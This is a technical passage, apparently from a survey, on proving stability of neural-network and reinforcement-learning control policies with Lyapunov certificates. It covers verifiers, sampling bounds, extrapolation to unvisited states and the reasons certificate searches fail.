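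Away from the goal, action limits restrict the region any certificate can cover. Suppose the next state is again 2x + u, with |u| at most 1. From a state above 1, the strongest correction gives 2x − 1, which is further from the goal than x. At exactly 1, the policy can at best stay there. No policy can bring a state above 1 or below −1 back to the goal, so any search for a certificate on the interval from −2 to 2 must fail, whatever family of functions it uses.

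With these limits, the policy −2.5x − ReLU(x) has four pieces between −1 and 1:

| State | Clipped action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.4 | 1 | 2x + 1 |
| −0.4 to 0 | −2.5x | −0.5x |
| 0 to 0.286 | −3.5x | −1.5x |
| 0.286 to 1 | −1 | 2x − 1 |

The V from the table of steps still falls at every nonzero state strictly between −1 and 1. Its largest sublevel set inside that interval runs only from −1 to 0.6, but the proof covers all states between −0.99 and 0.99 because each one leads to another state in that range. The closed loop recovers slowly near the edge. From 0.99, it takes seven steps to leave the saturated piece, and V falls by only 1% in the first. If the user required a decrease of 10% per step, this V would fail above 0.909.

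In larger systems, nobody knows in advance where the recoverable states end, so Chen and colleagues shrink the region until the search succeeds. No general stability test can replace this trial and error, because stability is undecidable for saturated linear systems as a class.

### Why verifiers leave out the goal

The required decrease in V shrinks to zero at the goal, but a verifier's rounding errors and tolerances may not shrink with it. With the V from the table, the decrease at a small positive state x is 0.1x. For the earlier closed loop, which maps x to 0.7x, the decrease with V = x² is 0.51x². If the verifier's error is one millionth, it can confirm the first decrease to within about 0.00001 of the goal, but the second only to within about 0.0014.

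Tools therefore exclude a small region around the goal. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) excludes everything within 10⁻⁶ of it. The paper reports a radius of about 10⁻⁴ for Fossil (Edwards and colleagues), about 10⁻² for LyZNet, which uses dReal, and about 0.1, after rescaling, for a recent method that uses α,β-CROWN. Hyperlyve can exclude a smaller region because its V is piecewise affine, with a constant slope on each piece, so the verifier only needs to bound the dynamics.

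A check that leaves out a region around the goal can't prove convergence to the goal by itself. In Chen and colleagues' first example, the quadratic V decreases by at least 7 × 10⁻⁷ everywhere outside a box of radius 0.0172, and the eigenvalues show that the closed loop is stable inside the box. This leaves a small gap, because a trajectory could enter the box and leave it again. For this example, their published matrices show that V also decreases inside the box, by at least 0.0022 times the squared distance from the goal, so the same function is valid inside and outside the box.

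If the goal lies on a boundary, no single matrix describes the closed loop nearby, but a scaling argument can replace the eigenvalue test. All the pieces that meet at the goal are linear without a constant, so halving a nearby state also halves the next state. If V scales in the same way, the percentage by which it falls depends only on the direction of the state, so checking a ring around the goal also covers the states inside it. In the one-ReLU example, checking x = 0.1 and x = −0.1 covers every smaller state.

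A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) also uses rings. Verifiers must check the Lyapunov conditions for a planar quadrotor at states where V lies between two randomly chosen positive values, so no ring contains the goal. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, trained the policy and V together and approximated the quadrotor's dynamics with a ReLU network.

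### How pieces and steep slopes raise the cost

A network's number of pieces depends on its number of units and of state variables. One layer of 64 ReLU units can divide a plane into at most 2,081 pieces, but a space with eight dimensions into as many as 5.1 billion. Trained networks often have far fewer. Yarbrough and colleagues listed all the pieces of two reinforcement learning networks with eight inputs within a given box:

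| Network | Hidden layers | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 2 of 64 units | 734 | 4.6 s |
| Rejoin, an aerospace task | 2 of 256 units | 6,370,164 | 940 s |

They did not try to certify either policy. Certification takes more work in discrete time because a method that gives each piece its own quadratic must also find which pieces lead to which in one step. There are about 539,000 pairs to check for 734 pieces, and about 40 trillion for 6.37 million pieces. Chen and colleagues' family avoids listing these pairs because it builds V directly from the next state.

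Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking whether a piecewise affine V is positive everywhere except at the goal is co-NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no complete verifier can be fast on every network.

Steep policies take more computation to verify, even when they have few pieces. If the Lipschitz constant doubles, a grid check in six dimensions needs 64 times as many points. Verifiers often estimate the constant by multiplying the layers' constants, which can greatly overestimate it. Three layers with a constant of 5 each give a bound of 125, even if the network never changes that steeply.

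A steeper policy also has a smaller linear piece around the goal. With actions limited to ±1, the policy u = clip(−100x) reaches its limits 0.01 from the goal, so the eigenvalue test applies only to states closer than that. The policies that chatter are an extreme case, with no linear piece around the goal.

### Searching with an exact model of the pieces

Chen and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier is exact, so it never rejects a valid V because of a loose approximation. They tested the search on two systems with two state variables each: an unstable version of a mass pushed along a line, and a pendulum that can touch an elastic wall, so the dynamics themselves have two pieces.

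| System | Policy | Family for V | Scale of region | Rounds | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 3 layers of 10 | quadratic | 0.89 | 10 | 9.8 s |
| Mass | 3 layers of 10 | piecewise quadratic | 1.00 | 5 | 51 s |
| Pendulum and wall | 2 layers of 20 | quadratic | 0.81 | 10 | 9.9 s |
| Pendulum and wall | 2 layers of 20 | piecewise quadratic | 1.00 | 9 | 124 s |

The scale is relative to a reference region, which for the mass is the region of attraction of the policy the network imitated. In both systems, the piecewise quadratic family worked on the whole reference region but took 5 to 13 times as long, partly because its verifier has to model two steps of the closed loop.

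For the mass, they also tried a version that projects each action onto the set of actions that respect the limits and keep the state in the region. The search then certified the whole reference region in 64 seconds. But the projection alters the policy. Also, for dynamics with several pieces, their verifier cannot represent a projection that also keeps the state in the region.

These networks were all trained to imitate model predictive control (MPC), not by reinforcement learning. MPC plans several steps ahead at each moment and applies the first action of the plan. Chen and colleagues also changed the last bias after training so that each network outputs exactly zero at the goal. The tests therefore show that the search can handle the pieces of a small network, but they don't cover a typical reinforcement learning policy, which may be unstable or may have a resting point that isn't the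 goal.

### Enclosing each unit between two lines

Another approach replaces the exact network with simpler bounds, so its cost doesn't depend on the number of pieces. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, require only that each unit's output w lie between two lines through the equilibrium. With v as the unit's input, measured like w from its value at the equilibrium, and α and β as the slopes, this becomes

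(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0

The two factors have the same sign exactly when w lies between αv and βv. ReLU and tanh both satisfy this with slopes of 0 and 1 when v and w are zero at the equilibrium. The program then looks for a quadratic V and weights λᵢ of at least zero such that

V(next state) − V(x) + Σᵢ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

for all nonzero combinations of state and unit outputs. For the actual network, the sum cannot be negative, so V must fall. For a linear system, finding V and the weights is a convex problem.

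With these bounds, V must work for every function between the lines. In the one-ReLU example, the next state is −0.5x − w, with w = ReLU(x). ReLU lies between 0 and x, but so does w = x, which would make the next state −1.5x. That system diverges, so no V can pass the test. Considering only states near the goal doesn't help, because if a ReLU unit's boundary passes through the goal, the bounds must include both of its slopes at any distance. Tanh is easier because it lies between 0.997v and v for inputs v within 0.1 of zero, so its bounds there can be very tight.

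Yin and colleagues used this method to certify a policy trained with reinforcement learning, which had two layers of 32 tanh units. It kept a pendulum upright with a torque of at most 0.7 N·m. They bounded the torque clipping between two lines, as they did each tanh unit. These bounds are looser when the network can request torques further above the limit. If it could request up to 1.4 N·m, for example, the actual torque would be between 0.5 and 1 times the request.

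Their certificate covers an ellipse of states within 0.73 radians, or 42°, of upright, whereas gravity doesn't exceed the torque limit until about 72°. Finding a large ellipse requires choosing the allowed range of inputs carefully, because a wider range leaves room for a larger ellipse but loosens the bounds. This result shows that certification after training can work for a reinforcement learning policy. But Yin and colleagues had kept all the network's biases at zero during training, which made the goal an equilibrium from the start, and tanh kept the policy smooth there.

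*Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses conditions with the same loss of precision so that a convex solver can handle them. Three polynomial conditions would instead describe ReLU exactly: w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0. The condition w ≥ 0 rules out w = x at negative states, the case that caused the failure in the one-ReLU example.

*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) uses polynomial conditions of this kind. It adds approximations for smooth activation functions, covers recurrent networks, and searches a larger class of functions V than earlier work. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) applies the same approach to discrete-time systems and distinguishes global from local Lyapunov functions.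 If a linear system has clipped actions and an eigenvalue above 1 in absolute value, only a local Lyapunov function can exist.

### Comparing the policy with a stable one

Comparing the network with a known stable policy avoids the search for V, but a small difference between the two does not guarantee convergence to the goal. A constant difference leaves an offset, as in the previous section. A difference that is zero at the goal can still make the goal unstable. For example, if the stable policy takes the state from x to 0.5x at each step and the difference has a slope of −2 near zero, the network takes x to −1.5x there.

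Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, therefore limit both the size of the difference and its Lipschitz constant near the goal. They describe these conditions as sufficient only, since a network that fails them may still behave well. Schwan and colleagues tested the conditions on networks of various sizes, trained to imitate an MPC policy for a mass on a line with clipped actions. For convergence to a neighbourhood of the goal, the difference had to stay below 0.167, and the larger networks achieved this. For convergence to the goal itself, the difference had to stay below 0.001 and its Lipschitz constant below 0.044. No network kept the difference below 0.001, and the Lipschitz constants were generally orders of magnitude too high.

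Schwan and colleagues' own test proved asymptotic stability for many of the same networks, including very small ones. It uses the MPC policy's optimal cost as V and checks directly that this cost falls when the network chooses the action. The test accepts larger differences from the MPC policy, since a network with different actions can still lower the cost. It failed for networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 12 units, which they attribute to chance in training. The test is also harder to compute because it requires solving a nonconvex mixed-integer quadratic program instead of a linear one.

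The second example, a power converter with two state variables, starts from an MPC policy designed to tolerate errors of up to 0.1 in the action. A clipped ReLU network with two layers of 50 units differed from that policy by at most 0.073. Because this error is within the tolerance, the system is guaranteed to converge to a small set around the goal. To guarantee convergence to the goal itself, the theorem replaces the network with a linear rule inside that set. This is a practical solution near the goal, but only for someone who is allowed to change the policy.

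### Piecewise affine certificates

Hyperlyve works in continuous time and splits the checked region into the pieces of V. On each piece, it checks positivity at the corners and then bounds how fast V changes. Yarbrough and colleagues tested it on a two-joint robot arm with four state variables and a policy with four layers of 64 tanh units. The search took 53 minutes, and Hyperlyve checked the final V in 143 seconds. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck failed to finish the same check within an hour.

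The arm's policy came from a training method designed to make trajectories converge, so it was probably easier to certify than a policy trained for reward alone. Hyperlyve's proof also assumes smooth closed-loop dynamics, an assumption that a tanh policy satisfies but a ReLU policy generally does not.

Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis*, address closed loops that are themselves ReLU networks, also in continuous time. They write V as the difference between two functions, each the maximum of several linear functions. V = max(x, −0.6x) from the one-ReLU example has this form. A condition on the slopes makes V positive away from the goal, so the search only has to find slopes that make V decrease. If it finds none, the user can add linear functions without redesigning a network.

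This method assumes that the goal is the closed loop's only equilibrium, but that may not be true for a trained policy. Wayment and colleagues also tested it on nonlinear systems that they had first approximated with ReLU networks, so for those systems the certificate applies to the approximation.

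## How does a policy act in states it never visited during training?

A policy's action in a state it never visited results from what the network learned in other states. Training depends only on the states the policy reaches, and the range of those states narrows as the policy improves. But a Lyapunov certificate must also hold in the unvisited states.

### How training weights states

The weight of a state x in the discounted return is

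d(x) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(xₜ = x)

where P(xₜ = x) is the probability (or, for continuous states, the probability density) that the system is at x at step t. A poor action at a state with a small d(x) costs little. If the policy never reaches x, every action there gives the same return.

In the first example, the next state is x + u, and each 200-step episode starts at a random state between −1 and 1. An untrained policy that outputs zero leaves each state where it started, so 10% of the data lie within 0.1 of the goal. The trained policy u = −0.3x spends an average of 4.4 steps per episode more than 0.1 from the goal, so about 98% of its data lie within that distance. A certificate for the whole interval must also hold on the outer 90%, where the trained policy produces about 2% of its data. Neither policy produces data outside the interval.

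Algorithms such as DDPG and SAC also train on stored steps from earlier versions of the policy. This keeps some poor trajectories in the data for a while, but the store has a limited size, so new steps replace the old ones.

### What sets the action elsewhere

A network uses the same weights at every state, so training at visited states can also change its actions at unvisited ones. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a linear policy u = Kx is trained by gradient descent on a linear system, each row of K changes only by linear combinations of the visited states. If K starts at zero, the action therefore stays zero at any state perpendicular to all the visited ones.

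For example, suppose there are two state variables, the next state is x + u, and every training episode starts at (1, 0). The cost is the squared distance from the goal. Training teaches the policy to send (1, 0) to the goal in one step, but no trajectory ever leaves the x₁ axis. The closed loop is then

(x₁, x₂) → (0, x₂)

The training cost is as low as possible, but every state on the x₂ axis, including (0, 1), is an equilibrium, so no Lyapunov function for the goal exists on any region around it.

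Now suppose the system swaps the two coordinates at each step before adding the action. Under the untrained policy, K = 0, the trajectory from (1, 0) alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the training data covers both directions. With 10-step episodes and the learning rate that Razin and colleagues use, the trained policy moves (0, 1) to (0.17, 0) and then to the goal. Training included (0, 1) because the untrained policy failed to reach the goal, and a policy that was good from the start would never have visited that state.

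Razin and colleagues also show that, among all linear policies with the lowest training cost, the one with the smallest weights outputs zero for any state perpendicular to all the initial states used in training. In their setting, a slight penalty on large weights would therefore favour this policy. Such penalties also make networks less steep and easier to verify, so making a policy easier to verify can conflict with making it act well in states it never visited.

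ReLU networks with random initial weights usually output actions near zero too. When Razin and colleagues trained such networks on a simulated pendulum and a quadcopter, both systems fell during the first training steps and so visited lower states. The trained policies worked almost perfectly from starting states lower than any used in training. By changing the training objective, the researchers also produced networks that did well from the training starting states but poorly from the lower ones, a difference that scores from the training starting states would not reveal.

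A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so it eventually becomes linear along any straight line away from its training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this happens almost immediately. They trained networks on various nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to the outputs outside the training range, along directions from the origin. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation in every case. They also proved that in very wide two-layer networks, the slope comes within ε of its final value at a distance proportional to 1/ε. The networks learned from correct outputs, not rewards, so the experiments show the shape of the extrapolation but not whether a policy's actions would be good.

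Xu and colleagues prove that, for the same wide networks, straight-line extrapolation is correct if the ideal action is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, extrapolation failed when one input was constant in the training data or always had the same sign. Data from a robot that has only walked forwards would have this defect.

If the ideal action is not linear, a policy that extrapolates along a straight line may work only within a limited distance of the goal. Suppose the goal is x = 0, the next state is x + 0.5x³ + u, and training within 0.5 of the goal produces u = −0.8x. The closed loop is 0.2x + 0.5x³, which shrinks every nonzero state in the training range to less than a third of its size. If the network continues the same line outside that range, the policy still brings the state to the goal from distances up to about 1.26. From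 1.3, the state moves to 1.36 and keeps growing. V = x² is therefore a valid certificate on the interval from −1 to 1, but no certificate exists on the interval from −2 to 2 because some states there move away from the goal.

When a ReLU policy's output keeps rising or falling linearly, it eventually reaches an action limit. Far from its training data, a clipped ReLU policy therefore tends to output the largest allowed action, in a direction that was never tested in training.

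Other activation functions extrapolate differently. A tanh network's output levels off far from its training data. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is less predictable. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network whose output diverged on both sides.

### Tests from unfamiliar starts

Two studies from 2018 showed that a good average score is a poor guide to how a policy acts from unusual starting states. Their algorithms are old, but their test designs are still useful.

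Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divided states into three kinds. On-policy states are ones the trained policy normally reaches, off-policy states are ones only other policies reach, and unreachable states are valid states that no policy can reach from the usual start. They tested networks that play Amidar, a video game in which the player scores by crossing line segments on a board while avoiding enemies. Every training game began from the same position.

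In one example, filling in a single segment before the game began cut the reward by an order of magnitude, even though it left the player closer to finishing the level. After such changes, the player mostly stood still. The network also consistently overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states. This means its estimate of the cost J was too low in states where it had no data to correct the error, which is another reason to distrust a learned critic as a Lyapunov function.

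Starting each training game with fifty random actions almost doubled the reward from altered starts. Longer training raised the ordinary score but slightly reduced performance from altered starts, as expected if the data narrow over time. However, a game with a single starting position is an extreme case, because most control tasks begin training episodes from a range of states.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested policies that had to keep a simulated humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom standing. The test starts came from the same distribution as the training starts, so the rare failures occurred within the training conditions. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, a typical policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Finding one fall by random testing would take 77 hours on average.

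Uesato and colleagues sped up the search with a network that predicts which starting states are dangerous. They trained it on earlier versions of the policy, which fell more often. The search then found a fall after a median of 33 episodes, which took about six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. In another comparison, random testing could not rank 36 of 50 policies because they never failed, but the predictor quickly exposed the weak ones. Someone who receives only the finished policy can't train the predictor this way. Where earlier versions exist, the search is worthwhile because a starting state from which the humanoid falls and stays down lies outside the region of attraction, so no valid certificate can cover it, however rare it is.

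In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) tested a ReLU policy on a continuous task, balancing a pole on a cart, from starts far outside the training range. The policy had hidden layers of 36 and 10 units. All four state variables began each training episode between −0.08 and 0.08. Test starts came from a box that extended to 0.2 m and 0.2 radians from the centre and to speeds of 10 m/s and 10 radians per second. The training starts fill about 1/100,000 of that box's volume. A test succeeded if the pole was within 0.05 radians of upright in the last of 40 seconds and the cart never moved more than 0.2 m from the centre. Xu and Tran used 80,979 starts to compare a detailed model of their laboratory system with a simplified linear one.

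| Model used in training | Model used in the test | Successful starts |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Detailed | 57% |
| Linear | Linear | 33% |
| Linear | Detailed | 20% |

Xu and Tran concentrated later samples around earlier successes, so these percentages don't measure shares of the box's volume. Some of the failures are also unavoidable. A cart that passes the centre at 10 m/s reaches the 0.2 m limit in about two control steps, too soon for any policy to stop it. A certificate search over this box would fail both because of such states and because of states where this policy fails but another could succeed.

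On the physical cart, the policy trained with the detailed model recovered from taps of up to about 14°, but much more slowly from clockwise taps than from anticlockwise ones. The equations of motion are the same in both directions, so the difference probably came from training. A network can therefore be easier to certify on one side of the goal than on the other.

*Reinforcement-learning-assisted control of four-roll mills* (2025) describes a policy trained to steer an object in a fluid from a single starting position. When the object started from each of 100 nearby positions on a grid, the policy did well in some parts of the grid and worse in others. It generally worked best under conditions close to those of its training.

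Designers can expose a policy to more states by randomizing the initial states in training, but they have to guess which states will matter. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes recovery policies that take over when a robot is about to fail. For two simulated robots, these policies succeeded with high probability from aggressively randomized initial states. But the four-legged robot was face up in all of those states, whereas in operation the main policy could also leave it face down.

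A policy can be tested in every state if there are few enough of them. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) does this for policies on small grids. It follows the closed loop from every cell until the path repeats. This gives the exact region of attraction by sorting the cells into those that reach the goal, those that stop elsewhere and those that enter a cycle.

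A continuous system has infinitely many states, so a similar test has to sample them. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) simulates many trajectories and counts where they end. It then divides the total height of the significant peaks in these counts outside the goal region by the height of the peak inside the region. A ratio near zero is a good sign, but the calculation ignores peaks below a chosen size, and even one small peak outside the goal region would invalidate a certificate.

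### What random samples can rule out

If a candidate V violates the decrease condition on a share p of the region, the chance of finding no violation at N states drawn independently and uniformly from the region is (1 − p)ᴺ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/N. If we test 1,000,000 states and find no violation, we can therefore be 95% confident that the violating share is below about 3 in a million.

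In many dimensions, a part of the region that fills a small share of its volume can still be wide. In six dimensions, a box 5% as wide as the region along each axis fills only 0.05⁶ of the volume, or about 1.6 parts in 100 million. A million random samples would miss it 98% of the time, and hitting it with 95% probability would take about 190 million. The table gives the width of a box that fills 3 millionths of the region.

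| State variables | Width along each axis |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17% |
| 4 | 4.2% |
| 6 | 12% |
| 12 | 35% |

For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, a million samples without a violation cannot rule out a box of violating states a third as wide as the whole region in every dimension.

Uniform sampling is especially poor at finding steady-state offsets and small limit cycles. If V fails only in a box around the goal that is 1% as wide as the region along each axis, then in six dimensions the box fills one trillionth of the region's volume. Sampling from the policy's own trajectories would find this violation easily, because the closed loop spends most of its time there. It would miss violations far from the goal, though, so a sensible check uses both kinds of sample.

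Sampled checks are still useful because they can reject a bad candidate within seconds. For large systems they may also be the only practical check, which is why Long and colleagues rely on them.

### Bounds for certificates learned from trajectories

Statistical learning theory can bound how often a learned certificate fails. In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) consider a continuous-time system with unknown dynamics. They draw n starting states independently from a distribution, observe the trajectory from each, and fit a V that satisfies the decrease condition, with a margin, along all of them. The bound applies to the probability that a trajectory from a new start, drawn from the same distribution, violates the condition anywhere.

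Boffi and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the draw of the n starts, this error is at most k/n, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where k is the effective number of adjustable parameters in V. The theorem assumes that all trajectories stay in a bounded set and that some V in the family fits them all with the required margin.

The guarantee depends on the distribution of initial states, so if that is the distribution used to train the policy, the bound doesn't cover a robot that someone pushes into an unusual posture. The bound also requires independent samples, so it doesn't apply directly to a learner that keeps adding counterexamples. A separate set of test trajectories avoids this second problem because the bound it gives is valid however the learner found V.

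Boffi and colleagues used such a test for a simulated four-legged robot that returns to standing after a random push. The robot ran a hand-tuned classical controller, not a reinforcement learning policy. They fitted V to 50,000 trajectories and tested it on 10,000 more, each about 200 steps long. Over 30 trials, the median upper bound on the error was 1.11% at 99% confidence. If V had held on every test trajectory, the bound would have been about 0.05%, so V must have failed on some. Those failures rule out a Lyapunov proof, but the result still indicates how often V can be trusted after a push of this kind.

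Under stronger assumptions, a small share of bad starts implies that V falls along trajectories from every state outside a ball around the goal. Suppose the starts are uniform over a region and the bad ones fill a small share ε of it. The bad set then cannot contain a ball larger than a certain radius, so every start far enough from the region's edge has a good start nearby. If trajectories from nearby starts stay close together, V must also fall along the trajectory from the bad start, though perhaps more slowly. The argument fails near the goal, where the required decrease is smaller than the possible difference between the two trajectories.

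The excluded ball shrinks very slowly as trajectories are added. In the simplest case, halving its radius takes 16 times as many trajectories for a system with two state variables and 4,096 times as many for one with six. Boffi and colleagues say that this exponential growth with the number of state variables is unavoidable without further assumptions about the system.

Incremental stability, the requirement that nearby trajectories stay close, is stronger than ordinary stability. Someone certifying a trained policy usually doesn't know whether the policy meets this requirement. The policies that Young and Pugeault found to have positive Lyapunov exponents fail to meet it over long times.

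### Certifying only the visited states

A policy's actions are best in the states it visits, but certifying only those states is not enough, because a function can meet all the Lyapunov conditions at every one of them even when the closed loop is unstable. In the earlier closed loop, where the deviation starts at 0.001 and grows by 1% per step, a 200-step episode visits states up to about 0.0073. Let V be zero at the goal and 0.01 − x at the visited states. This V is positive at all the visited states and falls at every step because the state is moving away from the goal. It does not prove stability because the trajectory leaves the visited states once it continues past the end of the episode.

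The checked set must therefore be invariant, meaning that any trajectory that starts in it stays in it. A certified sublevel set of V already has this property. A barrier function h, another kind of certificate that Dawson and colleagues survey, can also prove invariance. The set then consists of the states where h(x) ≤ 0, and in discrete time one has to show that h(g(x)) ≤ 0 at each of them. Because h keeps trajectories in the set, V only has to decrease there, and the set can follow the shape of the visited region more closely than a sublevel set of a simple V could.

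An invariant set can still be too thin to be useful. In the example from Razin and colleagues where the closed loop sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), the visited states all lie on the x₁ axis. That axis is invariant, and V = x₁² is a valid certificate there. But if a disturbance moves the state off the axis by 0.1, the policy never corrects the error. The certified set needs some width in every direction a disturbance could push the system.

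The invariant set also has to be larger than the set of intended starts, because it must contain every state the system passes through from those starts, including any that were rare in training. For example, Xu and Tran's cart almost certainly has to move faster than the 0.08 m/s allowed at the start to catch a pole that begins at 0.08 radians. Detours enlarge the set further, as when a docking policy first moves away from its target.

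With a fixed policy, the practical approach is to certify a small region around the goal and expand it outwards, as Richards and colleagues do. The certified region can stop growing before it reaches states where the policy fails, whereas a search over a large box chosen in advance has to succeed across the whole box. If the final region doesn't contain all the states the system will start from in use, the remaining options are to restrict those starting states or to train the policy on more varied ones.

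## Does a failed search show that the policy is unstable?

A failed search does not show that the policy is unstable. The verifier's counterexample is a state that rules out one candidate V, but the closed loop may still converge from that state. In the small example that introduced the search, V = x₁² + x₂² rises from (0, 1), yet a larger weight on x₂² gave a proof of stability. Refuting stability requires either a trajectory that starts near the goal and never converges to it, or trajectories that start ever closer to the goal and still move a fixed distance away. The verifier checks only one step of motion at a time, so it cannot return either kind of evidence.

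### What the converse theorems guarantee

A converse Lyapunov theorem shows that a stable system has a Lyapunov function. Jiang and Wang proved the standard version for discrete time in 2002, and *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (2016) restates it with a proof. Suppose that g is continuous and that a single bound limits the distance from the goal along every trajectory. Suppose also that this bound depends only on the starting distance and the number of steps, and that it shrinks to zero over time. Then there is a smooth V that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and that falls at every step by an amount that depends on the distance from the goal.

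The proof adds up a function of the distance along the whole trajectory:

V(x) = ρ(‖x‖) + ρ(‖g(x)‖) + ρ(‖g(g(x))‖) + …

One step of the closed loop removes the first term of the sum, so V falls by exactly ρ(‖x‖). The sum is like a policy's undiscounted total cost, except that we choose ρ to make it finite. The last step of the proof smooths V.

That choice can be difficult. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* gives the example of a closed loop that maps x to x/√(x² + 1). From x = 1, the state after k steps is 1/√(k + 1), which is about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. With ρ(s) = s², the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. With ρ(s) = s⁴, it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64. Choosing ρ in general requires already knowing how fast every trajectory converges, which would make a certificate unnecessary. In this example the much simpler V = x² also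 works, but the theorem does not help one find it.

Kellett and Teel (2005), in *On the robustness of KL-stability for difference inclusions*, showed that a smooth V that falls at every step to at most 1/e of its value exists exactly when the closed loop stays stable under some small perturbation, whose size may shrink to zero at the goal (as summarised in Kellett (2015), *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*). A V that falls more slowly can be rescaled to meet the 1/e condition. If g is continuous, stability is always robust in this sense. A ReLU or tanh policy with clipped actions is continuous, so the theorem covers it whenever the dynamics are also continuous.

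Policies that switch abruptly between actions may fall outside the theorem. Suppose the state x lies between 0 and 2, and the next state is 1 if x is above 1 and 0 otherwise. Every trajectory reaches 0 within two steps. But a continuous V would need V(1) ≤ V(x)/e for every x just above 1, and therefore V(1) ≤ V(1)/e, which is impossible because V(1) is positive. A small disturbance can also prevent convergence. If it adds 0.001 at each step, a state at 1.001 stays there forever.

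Sometimes a finite sum is enough. Suppose that a simple function U, such as the distance from the goal, is always lower after M steps, though not necessarily after one. Then

W(x) = U(x) + U(g(x)) + … + U(gᴹ⁻¹(x))

is a Lyapunov function, because one step changes it by U(gᴹ(x)) − U(x), which is negative. In the earlier one-ReLU example, |x| shrinks to 75% every two steps, and |x| + |g(x)| is exactly 2.5 times the V that certified it. *Computation of Lyapunov functions for nonlinear differential equations via a Massera-type construction* (2016) uses a finite-time decrease in this way in continuous time. *An Alternative Converse Lyapunov Theorem for Discrete-Time Systems* gives an explicit V in discrete time. It also proves that if the closed loop is linear on each of several cones that meet at the goal, and converges exponentially, then some V that is linear on cones certifies it. A ReLU policy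 whose boundaries pass through the goal produces such a loop when the dynamics are linear and the biases are zero.

The hard part is proving the M-step decrease at every state. With M = 50 and a policy of 128 units, the verifier would have to handle 6,400 units. Kellett compares converse theorems to Shannon's theorem on noisy channels, which proves that a good code exists without constructing one.

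### Five causes of failure

| Cause | Is there a certificate? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The closed loop is not asymptotically stable | No | A different policy or a weaker claim |
| The requested region extends beyond the region of attraction | Only for a smaller region | A smaller region |
| The family of candidates contains no certificate | Yes, outside the family | A richer family |
| The learner missed a certificate | Yes, in the family | Restarts or a better optimizer |
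| The verifier could not prove a valid candidate | Yes, and the learner has found it | Tighter bounds or more time |

Only the first row means that the policy is unstable at the goal. Several causes can occur together, so it is worth testing for the others after fixing one.

### Testing the closed loop

The equilibria are the solutions of g(x) = x. For a ReLU policy with linear dynamics, one can solve x = (A + BK)x + Bk exactly on each piece and keep the solutions that lie inside that piece. A mixed-integer solver can do this without listing the pieces. For other dynamics, one can run Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation, from many starting guesses, but it may miss some equilibria.

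If the goal is not an equilibrium, it has no Lyapunov function. If the requested region contains another equilibrium, a Lyapunov function V cannot decrease there, so the region is too large. For example, suppose the next state is 2x + u, where u is −1.5x clipped to between −1 and 1. The middle piece gives 0.5x = x, so x = 0. The right-hand piece gives 2x − 1 = x, so x = 1, and the left-hand piece gives 2x + 1 = x, so x = −1. It is best to solve for the equilibria first because some tools rely on assumptions about them. Yarbrough and colleagues, for instance, assume that the goal is the only equilibrium in the region they check.

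If the closed-loop map g is smooth at the goal, the eigenvalues of its matrix of derivatives there usually determine whether the goal is locally stable. If every eigenvalue has absolute value below 1, the goal is asymptotically stable and has a quadratic certificate on some small region. If any eigenvalue has absolute value above 1, the goal is unstable. If the largest absolute value is exactly 1, the test is inconclusive. For example, the maps x/√(x² + 1) and x + x³ both have slope 1 at zero, but only the first is stable there.

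If the goal lies on a boundary between pieces, the eigenvalues of single pieces can mislead, but those of a sequence of pieces can prove instability. The earlier two-variable example was stable on each piece and still grew every three steps. Its trajectory visits the piece with positive x, then the one with negative x, then the positive one again. Multiplying the three matrices in that order gives

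| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| New x | 0.525 | 0.135 |
| New y | −0.15 | 1.35 |

This matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.325, with eigenvector (0.169, 1). A trajectory that starts in that direction visits the pieces in the assumed order and returns to the same direction, 32.5% further out. The pattern then repeats, which proves instability without relying on simulation.

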